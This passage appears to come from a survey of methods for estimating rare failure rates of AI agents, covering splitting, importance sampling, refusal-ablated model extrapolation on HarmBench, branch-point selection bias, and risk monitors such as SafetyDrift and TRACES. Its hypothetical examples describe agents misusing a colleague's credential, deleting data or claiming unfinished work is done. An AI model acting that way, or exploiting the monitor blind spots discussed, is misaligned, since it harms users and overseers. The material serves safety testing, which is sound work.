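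At a failure rate of 4 percent, a correlation of 0.3 is roughly what one would get if 6 of the 50 prefixes led to failure a third of the time and the other 44 never did. The 4 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous prefixes happened to be sampled. This correlation corresponds to a $V_k$ of 7.2 in Lagnoux and Lezaud's formula for splitting, and both formulas give a relative error of about 42 percent for the overall contribution of 0.2 percent.

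As $K$ grows, the effective number of independent continuations per prefix approaches $1/\rho$, here 3.3, so the 50 prefixes are equivalent to at most about 167 independent continuations. Twenty continuations per prefix already give 149, and five would have given 114.

The tester can estimate $\rho$ from the data as long as most prefixes have at least two continuations. A simpler way to get a valid interval is to compute the failure share for each prefix and treat these shares as the data, so the standard error comes from the spread between prefixes.

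### How many continuations, and from which states

The best number of continuations depends on the cost of finding each prefix. Let $c_1$ be the cost of reaching the risky state once, including all the episodes that never get there, and $c_2$ the cost of one continuation. A budget $B$ pays for $m = B/(c_1 + K c_2)$ prefixes, so the variance is proportional to

$$(c_1 + K c_2)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

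Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

In the worked example each arrival takes 20 episodes. If a continuation costs half as much as an episode, $c_1/c_2 = 40$ and the best $K$ is about 10. For a budget equal to 1,500 full episodes, the relative error of the 4 percent rate changes with $K$ as follows:

| Continuations per prefix | Prefixes | Total continuations | Relative error |
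|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 | 57% |
| 3 | 70 | 209 | 43% |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 38% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 2,143 | 59% |

Running 5 to 20 continuations per prefix is fine, but 100 are no better than one. If logs already contain thousands of suitable prefixes, $c_1$ is close to zero and the tester should take many prefixes with one or two continuations each. If only a handful exist, the tester has no other use for the budget and can keep adding continuations until they approach the ceiling of $1/\rho$.

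A similar calculation divides effort between kinds of situation, or *strata*. Let stratum $j$ account for a known share $q_j$ of episodes, with failure rate $r_j$ and cost $c_j$ per run. The overall rate is $\sum_j q_j r_j$. If runs are independent, its variance for a given budget is smallest when

$$n_j \propto q_j\sqrt{\frac{r_j(1-r_j)}{c_j}}.$$

Suppose rejected credentials occur in 5 percent of sessions and have a failure rate of 4 percent, file deletions occur in 1 percent and have a failure rate of 10 percent, and all other sessions fail once in 10,000. If every run takes the same resources, then out of 1,000 runs, about 440 should go to credentials, 135 to deletions and 425 to everything else. The ordinary sessions get nearly as many runs as the credential cases because there are so many of them. OpenAI has proposed stratified sampling of this general kind for tail risks. The formula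 needs the failure rates that the tester is trying to estimate, so in practice the tester runs a small pilot first. The formula would assign no runs to a stratum with no failures in the pilot, so the tester should give that stratum a reasonable share anyway.

### Weight collapse

If an altered policy doubles the probability of the chosen action at each of two steps, the weight is $1/4$. If it doubles it at each of 20 steps, the weight is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

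Small weights are not a problem if every failing episode has the same one, because the estimate is then the observed failure share multiplied by that weight. But weights usually differ, and their average over all altered episodes is exactly one, so if nearly all of them are tiny, a few must be huge.

Take an agent that chooses the riskier of two actions with probability 0.3 at each step, and alter it so that it does so with probability 0.6. A risky choice multiplies the weight by 0.5 and a safe one by $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. The average factor is one, but the average squared factor is 1.375. Dividing the number of episodes by the average squared weight gives a rough *effective sample size*, the number of unweighted episodes that would be equally informative. After two altered steps, 1,000 episodes are worth about 530. After 20, they are worth fewer than two. (This measures general damage to the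 sample. For a failure that required the risky choice at all 20 steps, the same alteration would be excellent, because every failing episode would have the same weight.)

This gets much worse when the weight is a product of per-token factors. If altering the policy raised the average squared factor to only 1.01 per token, the average squared weight over one of the 4,069-token airline episodes would be about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

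With branching, the tester can take the prefix from the original policy, alter only the next few tokens, and let the original policy generate the rest of the episode. Every unaltered token contributes a factor of one to the importance weight, so the weight stays manageable however long the episode is.

### Altering only the critical moments

The best-known demonstration of sparse alteration comes from driving. Crashes are so rare that proving a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) altered the behaviour of the vehicles around the car under test, but not the car itself. This corresponds to editing the user's messages, but here they could compute the weights because they had fitted a model of ordinary traffic to large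 sets of recorded driving. The model assigns a probability to each manoeuvre of each vehicle, and the weight of a test is the product of these probabilities divided by the product of the altered probabilities.

Each vehicle takes one of 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, and altering every action would make the weights collapse, so the vehicles drive normally until a measure of danger indicates that a crash could happen within about a second. The most threatening vehicle then makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability $\varepsilon$ learned by a neural network. If ordinary drivers would make this manoeuvre with probability $u$, the weight is multiplied by $u/\varepsilon$ when it happens and by $(1-u)/(1-\varepsilon)$ when it doesn't. Training the network only on critical moments excluded 99.78 percent of the steps in simulations of a 400-metre drive on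 a two-lane highway.

The altered traffic produced crashes in 0.32 percent of these drives, compared with 1.58 per 10 million drives in ordinary traffic, so crashes had an average weight of about 1/20,000. The weighted crash rates matched those from 234 million ordinary simulated drives within the precision of the tests. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 drives on average to estimate the crash rate with a relative half-width of 30 percent, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed with ordinary traffic. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the reduction was a factor of 940.

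They also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other, roughly 100,000 times fewer than ordinary traffic would require. But they simplified the traffic model for these trials, because even the accelerated tests would otherwise have taken around 10,000 laps. The factor of about 2,000 from the simulations with the full traffic model is therefore a better guide to the speedup.

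In one failure that also matters for agents, Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, and the resulting estimates were too low. If such a network stops choosing a manoeuvre that causes crashes, its new training data no longer includes those crashes, so nothing in the data leads it to choose the manoeuvre again. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that made the adversarial manoeuvre 1 percent of the time.

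The original probabilities are easier to obtain for an agent's own actions than for traffic, because the model computes them. But a car's position and speed determine fairly well whether it could crash in the next second, and there is no comparable measure of danger for an agent, such as a rule for telling when it is about to misuse a credential.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the alteration instead of designing it. They hold the input fixed and estimate how often a language model's output contains a specified event. Their *proposal*, the distribution from which they sample, is a copy of the model with small trainable adjustments to its parameters. The method works as follows:

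1. Sample 128 outputs from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the proposal to increase a *surrogate*, a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely, minus a penalty for moving each next-token distribution away from the original model's.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the weights in the batch vary too much, and relax it if they vary little.
4. After 300 rounds, freeze the proposal, draw fresh outputs, and compute the weighted estimate using the exact yes-or-no definition of the event.

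The surrogate can be simpler than the event. For an event in which an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards only the delete command. Samples in which the agent deletes something without the permissions are wasted, but they don't bias the estimate. A surrogate that misses some of the ways the event can happen does much more harm.

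To see why, let $g$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that contain the event, and let $v$ be the variance of the weights among those outputs, divided by their squared mean. In this notation, Yang and colleagues' formula for the error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-g}{g} + \frac{v}{g}\right].$$

The first term is the error of direct sampling for an event with probability $g$. The second is the error added by unequal weights, and it is zero only if the proposal raises the probability of every failing output by the same factor. Yang and colleagues call it *under-coverage* when a proposal gives some failing outputs far less than their proper share of the probability.

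Suppose a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 happens by two routes, each with probability 1 in 20,000. A proposal takes the first route half the time and leaves the second at its original probability. In 1,000 samples, about 500 take the first route, each with weight 0.0001. There is a 95 percent chance that none takes the second. The estimate is then half the true rate, and the observed failures all have equal weights, so every diagnostic based on those weights looks perfect. Otherwise, a single sample with weight 1 raises the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. The estimate is right on average but usually too low, as with a poor importance function in splitting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect outputs that the proposal never samples.

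They tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a story of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are artificial, but precise reference values can be computed for them by adding up the token's probability at each position along ordinary outputs, without waiting for the token to appear. With about a million outputs, the reference values had a relative error near 1 percent, even for probabilities of a few in a billion.

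For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, the trained proposals needed about 1,100 samples for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 samples per event, but even including training, the proposals reduced computing time by a factor of about 950. A factor of ten is a loose standard, though it may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves more attention.

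The advantage shrinks for more complicated or more common events. For three specified words in a given order, the method cut computing time by a factor of 35 when the event's probability was about 1 in 800,000, but it was slower than direct sampling when the probability was 1 in 10,000. For three words in any order, where the proposal has to cover every ordering, the largest reduction was a factor of 11.

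Several alternatives did worse. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the proposal towards its highest-scoring samples, gave no measurable gain on single tokens in 50-token outputs. A Markov-chain method that cuts an output at a random point and regenerates the rest found no instances of the three tested events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. Yang and colleagues also tried a relative of splitting that copies promising partial outputs, which was slightly less efficient than direct sampling on ten token events. The copies concentrated on a few high-scoring openings. Single-token events are close to the worst case for any such method.

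None of these experiments involved tools or an environment, and the longest outputs were about one-eightieth as long as an airline episode. But the fixed input can be any length without adding factors to the weight, so a tester could use a recorded prefix as the input and train a proposal for the next 50 tokens. That would require access to the model's parameters and a separate training run for each event, and perhaps for each prefix.

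### Extrapolating from a partly unaligned model

Developers often have a version of the model with less safety training, in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use such a version without computing importance weights. At each token, they mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that lacks the internal direction that produces refusals. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the mix, from 0 (the unsafe copy) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate wherever the rate is below 50 percent, and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

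The test used prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with which the original model had never complied in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. It also beat importance sampling with the unsafe copy as the proposal. This is unsurprising because the unsafe copy differs from the original over entire responses, so the weights can easily collapse.

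This result concerns ranking prompts by risk and doesn't establish that the extrapolated rates are accurate. A method could rank prompts well even if all its rates were wrong by the same factor of ten. The straight line is also an empirical regularity, which Pernice and Aranguri say may not hold in other settings. If the line bends between the last measured point and the original model, the estimate is biased, and more samples will make it more precise without removing the bias. Because the mixture's token probabilities are known, a tester could check for this by using importance weights to estimate the rate from a mixture close to the original model, where the weights vary least, and comparing the result with the extrapolated rate.

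## How branch points are chosen and how the choice biases estimates

The earlier worked examples branched at a rejected credential, which is easy to recognise in a log. Most episodes have dozens of possible branch points and no obvious choice among them. A well-chosen branch point produces more failures among the continuations. But a tester who chooses branch points based on how recorded episodes ended will overestimate the failure rate, sometimes by a large factor.

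### Fixed turns and irreversible actions

A tester can branch at fixed turns, for example after every tenth tool call. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or a theory of what is dangerous, and it can't favour episodes that later failed. But the tenth call may be a login in one episode and a deletion in another, so most continuations start far from any decision that matters and are wasted.

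Another option is to branch at tool calls that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a table. The tester needs a list of these calls and will miss failures that don't involve one, such as a final message claiming that unfinished work is done. A list of tool names also isn't enough when the agent has a general-purpose shell, because the same tool can both read a directory and delete it.

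Whether the tester cuts before or after a tool call affects what resampling can estimate. Suppose they search the logs for deletions and cut just before each one. This search skips similar states in which the agent left the files alone, so resampling will overestimate how often the agent deletes. Cutting after the agent has written the command, but before the machine runs it, avoids this bias because the command is part of the prefix, but by then the agent has already made its choice. To sample that choice, the tester needs to select branch points by an earlier condition, such as a full disk and a request to free up space, whether or not a deletion followed.

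### Uncertainty about the next action

Some methods for training agents branch where the model is least sure what to do. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) measures this by the *entropy* of the next token,

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t)\log \pi(a \mid h_t),$$

which is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. It runs the agent once, computes the entropy at each boundary between agent steps, and branches at the highest values, at least 64 tokens apart. The purpose is to avoid paying for near-identical continuations.

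Branching at the few steps with the highest entropy is slightly flawed for estimating a rate, because whether a step is among them depends on the entropies of later steps. A fixed entropy threshold avoids this problem, since whether a step passes it depends only on that step's own entropy.

The first token may also be a poor indicator of the action. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes an alternative that samples the whole next tool call several times and computes the entropy of each tool's share of the samples. This method works without token probabilities but requires several extra samples at every step. It also counts only tool names, so an agent that does everything through one shell would always appear certain.

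### Measuring the change in outcome

Neither kind of entropy shows whether the choice affects the outcome. You can test this directly by resampling from successive points and seeing where the outcomes change. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this token by token for GPT-3.5. At every position in one generated answer, the base path, they inserted each next token that had a probability of at least 5 percent and sampled 30 completions from it. They weighted the final answers by the inserted token's probability to get a distribution for each position, then used a statistical model to find abrupt shifts.

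One example question required identifying an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, nearly every completion ended with Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at innocuous tokens, such as an opening parenthesis. The analysis detected at least one shift in 63 percent of answers to a letter puzzle and 43 percent of answers to general knowledge questions, but in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. It took about a million tokens per answer.

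With so few completions, many apparent shifts are noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 completions per branch for most questions and 1,000 for a few. With that much data, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The remaining differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected from independent sampling.

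Since neighbouring positions between forks have similar distributions, a tester can pool their counts. With 30 completions at every fourth token, this was worth about as much as taking 100. It didn't help at the largest forks, which are the ones a tester most wants to locate. Wide spacing was harmful there too. Close to forks, the error on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.07 when the sampled positions were 4 tokens apart to 0.16 when they were 16 apart, and then levelled off because the analysis had effectively missed the fork. Fixed intervals are therefore cheap but can step right over a decision. (All of this comes from multiple-choice questions with short answers, so the useful spacing for agents is unknown.)

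The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a faster search. It estimates the chance of success at both ends of a segment, splits the segment if the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, and repeats this down to single tokens. The search finds every important token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it moved in both. While a model was solving a mathematics problem, its chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then recovered to 0.80 after it wrote "But wait". A search with a threshold of 0.2 would compare 0.69 with 0.80, leave the segment unsplit, and miss both drops.

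Ko and colleagues instead estimated the chance of success at every token, using 64 continuations each, for seven models on three mathematics benchmarks. This took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 answers, or about 2.5 GPU-hours per answer. They call a token a cliff if the estimated chance of success drops there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise. Selecting the biggest drops in noisy data exaggerates them, so they drew fresh continuations after locating the cliffs. For incorrect answers by Llama-3.1-8B to grade-school problems, continuations succeeded 60 percent of the time from just before the first cliff and 23 percent of the time from just after it.

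### Uncertain choices that don't matter

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often open different lines of reasoning. But most have little effect on the outcome. In Ko and colleagues' data, 22 to 36 percent of all tokens were uncertain, depending on the model, yet the 1,610 answers contained only 709 cliffs. *APPO* (2026), another method for training agents, raises the same objection to entropy and adds a term for how a token affects what follows.

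Low entropy is more informative. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of failure from prefix $h$, which is the average of the failure probabilities after each possible next token. If the model chooses token $a$ with probability $\pi$, then

$$f(h,a) - f(h) = (1-\pi)\,\bigl[f(h,a) - \bar f_{\text{other}}\bigr] \le 1-\pi,$$

where $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the other tokens. A token that the model was 99 percent sure to write therefore can't raise the failure probability by more than one percentage point.

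This casts doubt on Ko and colleagues' finding that between 9 and 48 percent of cliffs, depending on the model, were at tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99 percent. Every cliff is an estimated drop of at least 18 points, so if the continuations came from the same distribution as the original token, the cliffs at these tokens must be almost entirely noise. Noise could produce enough of them, since a constant success rate of 50 percent would still yield about three cliffs per thousand tokens. It would also explain why training a model to avoid these cliffs helped less than training it to avoid the others, although Ko and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of changing such a probable choice.

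The same bound explains why, as *ARES* (2025) observes, words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even though they mark a turn in the reasoning. By the time the model writes such a word, earlier tokens have made the turn nearly inevitable. *ARES* finds that averaging entropy over several tokens locates critical passages better than single-token entropy does.

Entropy can still be useful when combined with other signals. *TIDE* (2026) multiplies it by a second measure and finds that disturbing the 5 percent of tokens with the highest product lowers accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5 percent.

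When failures are rare, however, one percentage point is a large difference in risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of taking the colleague's credential at some step, and otherwise always stops and tells the user. The entropy of that choice is only 0.056, while an even choice between two polite phrasings has twelve times as much. A rule that branches at the highest entropies would pick the phrasing and skip the credential step, even though a 1 percent risk is a hundred times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It would also miss jumps in risk that come from the environment, such as a directory listing that reveals the credential, because the model doesn't generate that text.

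### Asking a model to name the turn

A language model can read a whole trajectory and identify the step that mattered. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to read the question, full record and final outcome of successful video-search episodes and name the one step where the process could have gone several ways. This takes far less compute than resampling and accounts for what the steps mean. The audits of recorded sessions discussed later also use a model to choose where to cut.

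When a model judges where a trajectory went wrong, its answer may depend on what it knows about the ending. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi et al., 2026) varied how much of a trajectory the judging model could see, using episodes in which an agent looks for the files it should change to fix a bug. When later steps were visible, the judges systematically shifted the blame towards them. For example, if an agent went wrong at step 5 but the error only became obvious at step 30, a judge that sees step 30 will tend to choose a step near it.

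He et al. also tried to measure the true effect of each step by running 8 continuations from each of 190 prefixes in 38 tasks, but the effects were too weak to locate with a feasible number of continuations. This isn't surprising, because for a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent, the difference between two rates, each estimated from 8 continuations, has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The outcomes varied mainly between tasks rather than between steps of the same task. If this holds more widely, a tester with a limited budget should sample more tasks before refining where to branch within each one.

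### SafetyDrift: risk from a Markov chain

A learned risk score estimates from the prefix how likely the episode is to end in failure. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) built one from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. It labelled each step by the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool the agent had used, and whether the agent's actions were reversible. Twelve rules turn these labels into five states, from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading a sensitive file gives "mild", and following it with an irreversible network request gives "violated".

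They counted 2,375 transitions between these states in 285 training runs. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the next step and the probability of a violation within five steps.

| Current state | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated | Violated within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – | 27% |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 45% |
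| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 | 30% |

To compute the last column, let $v_h(i)$ be the probability of a violation within $h$ steps from state $i$. It is 1 if the state is already "violated", and $v_0$ is 0 for all other states. Then

$$v_h(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_{h-1}(j),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. From "critical", for instance, this gives $1 - 0.93^5 \approx 30\%$. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3 percent for "mild" and 29.5 percent for "critical"; the small differences come from rounding in the table.

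Dhodapkar and Pishori's model has no state for finished tasks, so the probability of a violation is 1 from every state if $h$ is large enough. They conclude that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but 96 percent of their own system administration runs ended without one. For the same reason, the five-step figures apply only to runs that last five more steps.

The calculation also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption). Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this assumption and rejected it. Predictions of the next state were right 75.3 percent of the time when based on the current state alone, and 83.6 percent when based on the last three. The problem is also visible in the table, where "mild" appears more dangerous than "critical" because "mild" states occur disproportionately in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation.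 The five-step probability from "mild" is 85 percent in those tasks, compared with 45 percent overall. In system administration and debugging, it is below 5 percent from any state.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their model as a live monitor, not as a rule for branching. On 72 held-out runs, it caught 94.7 percent of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. Task type alone does about as well, since flagging every communication and data-handling task from the start would catch 97 percent of violations across all 357 runs, with false alarms on 12 percent of safe runs. The monitor's steps and states therefore add little evidence about where within an episode to branch. The labels are also crude, because the rules count an email sent after reading sensitive data as a violation even if the agent had removed that data from the message.

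A tester using this score for splitting should at least fit it separately for each type of task. They would also have to allow for skipped levels, since runs can jump straight from "mild" to "violated".

### TRACES: risk from hidden representations

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a trajectory without handwritten states. A second language model, the observer, processes the trajectory, and a small network uses the observer's internal activations at each step to estimate the probability that the whole trajectory will be unsafe. The network carries a running summary from step to step, so its score for a prefix depends only on the text up to that point.

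Training needs only one label per trajectory. It pushes the score down at every step of a safe trajectory. In an unsafe trajectory, it pushes the score up, weakly at early steps and more strongly at later ones, and also rewards higher scores for later prefixes than for earlier ones.

TRACES scored 82.2 on the ATBench benchmark, compared with 62.9 for the best competing auditor, on a measure of how well the scores separate unfinished unsafe trajectories from safe ones. Guessing would score about 50. At the chosen alarm threshold, the two versions of TRACES flagged 41 and 48 percent of unsafe trajectories before they ended. About a quarter of early alarms were false in the version that Li and colleagues analysed further. When they gave every prefix the label of its whole trajectory, the system flagged 87 percent of unsafe trajectories early, but nearly half of the early alarms were false.

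TRACES seems a more promising score for branching because it ranks prefixes by risk before the outcome is known. But it was trained on synthetic trajectories that ended safely or unsafely, and the agent under test may fail in different situations. The internal pattern most strongly associated with unsafe trajectories was continuing after a search returned irrelevant pages. Another pattern, access to accounts with credentials, was only weakly associated. Unsafe trajectories supplied 57 percent of its strongest examples, but they make up about half of the benchmark anyway. TRACES might therefore give a low score to a prefix in which the agent misuses a colleague's credential.

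Li and colleagues did not test TRACES as a branching rule either. Their benchmarks have no working environment, so they could not continue episodes from intermediate states. In their closest experiment, they sampled several candidate next actions from recorded prefixes, scored each with TRACES, and trained a model to prefer the lower-risk ones. A judge then rated 18 percent of the model's actions unsafe, down from 22 percent.

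### Hindsight selection

Branching from episodes that are known to have failed, instead of using scores to choose branch points, is *hindsight selection*. It biases the estimated failure rate even if every continuation is a faithful sample from the real policy.

Suppose that 1,000 episodes reach what looks like the same situation. Half of the prefixes lead to failure 2 percent of the time, and the other half 20 percent of the time, for reasons the tester can't see. The average failure rate is 11 percent. The original endings are distributed as follows:

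| Failure rate from the prefix | Episodes | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |

If the tester restores only the 110 failed episodes, 100 of them have the dangerous kind of prefix. New continuations will therefore fail at a rate of

$$\frac{10 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.20}{110} \approx 18.4\%.$$

New continuations fail about 10.1 percent of the time when they start from the 890 episodes that passed. Running more continuations from the failed episodes only makes the tester more confident in the estimate of 18.4 percent.

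In general, if $r$ is the failure probability from a prefix, the rate among prefixes taken from failed runs is

$$\frac{E[r^2]}{E[r]} = \bar r\,(1+V),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r$ and $V$ is its variance divided by $\bar r^2$, the same measure of unequal entries that appeared in the variance formula for splitting. Here $V$ is 0.67. In the earlier example where only one machine in ten has a colleague's credential to find, it is 9, so hindsight selection would overestimate the rate tenfold. If 1 percent of prefixes lead to failure half the time and the rest do so once in a thousand, the true average is 0.6 percent, but prefixes from failed runs fail again about 42 percent of the time. The bias is largest where failures are rare and concentrated, which is also where testers have most reason to branch.

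Results from branch points chosen in hindsight also can't be converted into an overall rate. If the tester branches from each failed episode just before the step that made it fail, the episodes that passed have no matching point, so the tester can't tell how often ordinary episodes reach such a state.

### Rules that use only the prefix

The remedy is to decide whether to branch using only the state at that moment, which includes the files and databases as well as the text.

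1. Write the rule before looking at the outcomes of the episodes that will supply the estimate. A tester can study failures in a separate set of logs to come up with it.
2. Apply it to passing and failing episodes alike, and branch where its condition first holds.
3. Record how many episodes the rule selected and out of how many.
4. Continue all the selected prefixes, or a random sample of them, and multiply the failure rate by the share of episodes selected.

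In the example, the rule would select all 1,000 prefixes and the continuations would fail 11 percent of the time.

The tester can still continue a larger share of the failed episodes, as long as they correct for it. They might restore all 110 failed episodes and 110 of the 890 that passed, giving each passing one a weight of 8.1. The weighted average of 18.4 and 10.1 percent is again 11 percent. This works only if the rule for choosing the cut in each episode doesn't use that episode's outcome. The estimate must also exclude the original endings, because the tester used them to choose the sample.

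A language model can apply such a rule if the tester shows it one prefix at a time and asks whether a consequential decision is near. TRACES and SafetyDrift scores also meet the condition when the tester uses a fixed threshold.

### When the score misses a route to failure

A prefix-only rule can still lead to an underestimate if the tester ignores the episodes the rule doesn't select. Suppose a risk score flags 100 of 1,000 episodes, and these fail 10 percent of the time. The other 900 fail 1 percent of the time by a route that doesn't affect the score. The flagged episodes add 1.0 percentage point to the overall failure rate and the others add 0.9, so a tester who branches only from flagged episodes finds only about half of the true 1.9 percent failure rate.

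Randomly sampling some of the unflagged episodes as well removes the bias, but with one continuation from each of 45 episodes, there is a 64 percent chance that none fails. Most estimates are therefore still too low, as they are with a poor importance function. A tester who can't run a larger sample should report the 1.0 percent as the contribution of the flagged states, with an upper bound for the rest.

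### Where hindsight is useful

This bias doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find failures. In the two-group example, prefixes from failed runs produce about 1.7 times as many failures per continuation as prefixes chosen at random. In the more concentrated example, they produce about 70 times as many. A tester collecting examples for a monitor or for training should therefore branch from failed runs.

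A developer debugging a particular failure also has to start from that failure. The failure rates before and after a step depend only on the states at those two points, not on how the developer chose the episode. As with cliffs, the developer should confirm the largest jump in failure rate with fresh continuations.

If the developer uses the same prefixes to show that a new model is safer, the comparison is biased in the new model's favor. Suppose the old and new models both fail 11 percent of the time on average, but in unrelated situations. On prefixes from the old model's failures, the old model fails again 18.4 percent of the time and the new one 11 percent. The new model looks 40 percent safer even though it is no better overall. Prefixes from the new model's failures would make the old one look safer by the same amount.

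## Experiments that branch simulated episodes

After choosing a branch point, a tester has to restore it. This is easiest in a simulation, where the tester controls the user, the tools and the database. The experiments in this section branch simulated episodes to look for failures. They show that branching can find more failures than whole runs do for the same number of tokens, at least when the tester also changes what the agent encounters. None of them measured how often those failures would happen in real use.

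### What a snapshot has to contain

Nakash and colleagues, at IBM Research, call their method for testing customer-service agents DIVERT. It saves a snapshot just before each message from the simulated user, containing:

- the dialogue so far, including tool calls and their results
- the agent's memory and intermediate reasoning
- the simulated user's internal state
- the tools' database, with every change the agent has made to it
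- the routing state, which records whose turn it is, which message is on its way, and how many steps and errors have occurred
- the random seed.

The routing state matters because DIVERT stops an episode after 100 steps or 10 errors. If a restored run restarted these counts from zero, it could go on longer than any ordinary episode.

If the model's server is deterministic, restoring the seed makes every unaltered continuation from a snapshot identical. This is useful for debugging, but a tester who wants a sample of continuations should restore everything else and draw a new seed each time. Some agent software gives no control over the seed. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) had this problem when comparing pairs of branches from a coding agent's checkpoints, so it repeated the pairs instead of matching seeds.

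Pasting the old messages into a new session restores only the dialogue. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rewinding the conversation undoes neither the database changes nor the report. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database changed, so the resumed agent may repeat the changes. The paper's system records an action that reverses each supported change to a remote service, and runs these actions when it rewinds. It can't reverse actions that have no undo, such as sending an email.

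Another way to restore a state is to reset the environment and repeat the agent's recorded actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does this for two simulated environments whose engines can't save their state. Replaying actions works only if the environment responds the same way each time and the tester can also reset everything outside the environment.

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) tested how much the missing state can matter. They built a repair task in which part of the progress was stored in a database outside the code repository, stopped work partway, and had new agents finish it. The new agents solved the task in 0 of 5 attempts when they started from the original machine, 0 of 5 when they received only the saved code changes, and 4 of 5 when they had a full snapshot of the machine. Graviet and Shah designed the task to bring out this difference,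 and on another task the saved code changes were enough.

In the one failure with a full snapshot, the database was there, but the new agent didn't notice that a step remained. Graviet and Shah give each new agent a fresh context, so it had the old machine but not the old conversation ($e_t$ but not $h_t$, in the notation from the beginning). Restoring only the machine may be fine for finishing a task, but it doesn't sample what the original agent would have done next.

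Even a snapshot of a whole machine can be incomplete. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves running processes, including the browser's memory, but has to close network connections when it restores those processes. It warns that its checks don't prove the restored state is equivalent to the original. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, avoids much of the problem by forbidding background processes, so that the disk and the agent's context together hold everything that persists between turns.

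A simple statistical check applies to all these methods. If the tester chose the branch points without looking at the endings, the original ending of each episode is one more continuation from its branch point. Across many episodes, restored runs should therefore fail about as often as the originals. If they don't, the snapshot probably omits part of the state.

### How DIVERT works

Nakash and colleagues tested DIVERT on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 114 for a telecom company. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a stated goal, and a program checks whether the agent reached the right outcome. DIVERT goes through the following steps for each task:

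1. Run several full episodes and save snapshots along the way.
2. Take one of the recorded trajectories, going through them in turn so that failed ones get no preference.
3. Show the whole trajectory to a language model, the junction chooser, and ask which user message would change the agent's behaviour most if it were different.
4. Have a model write three alternatives to that message that keep the customer's goal but challenge the agent.
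5. Keep the alternative whose embedding is least similar to that of the original message.
6. Restore the snapshot from just before the message, insert the new one, and run the episode to its end.
7. Add the result to the recorded trajectories, so that later branches can start from it.

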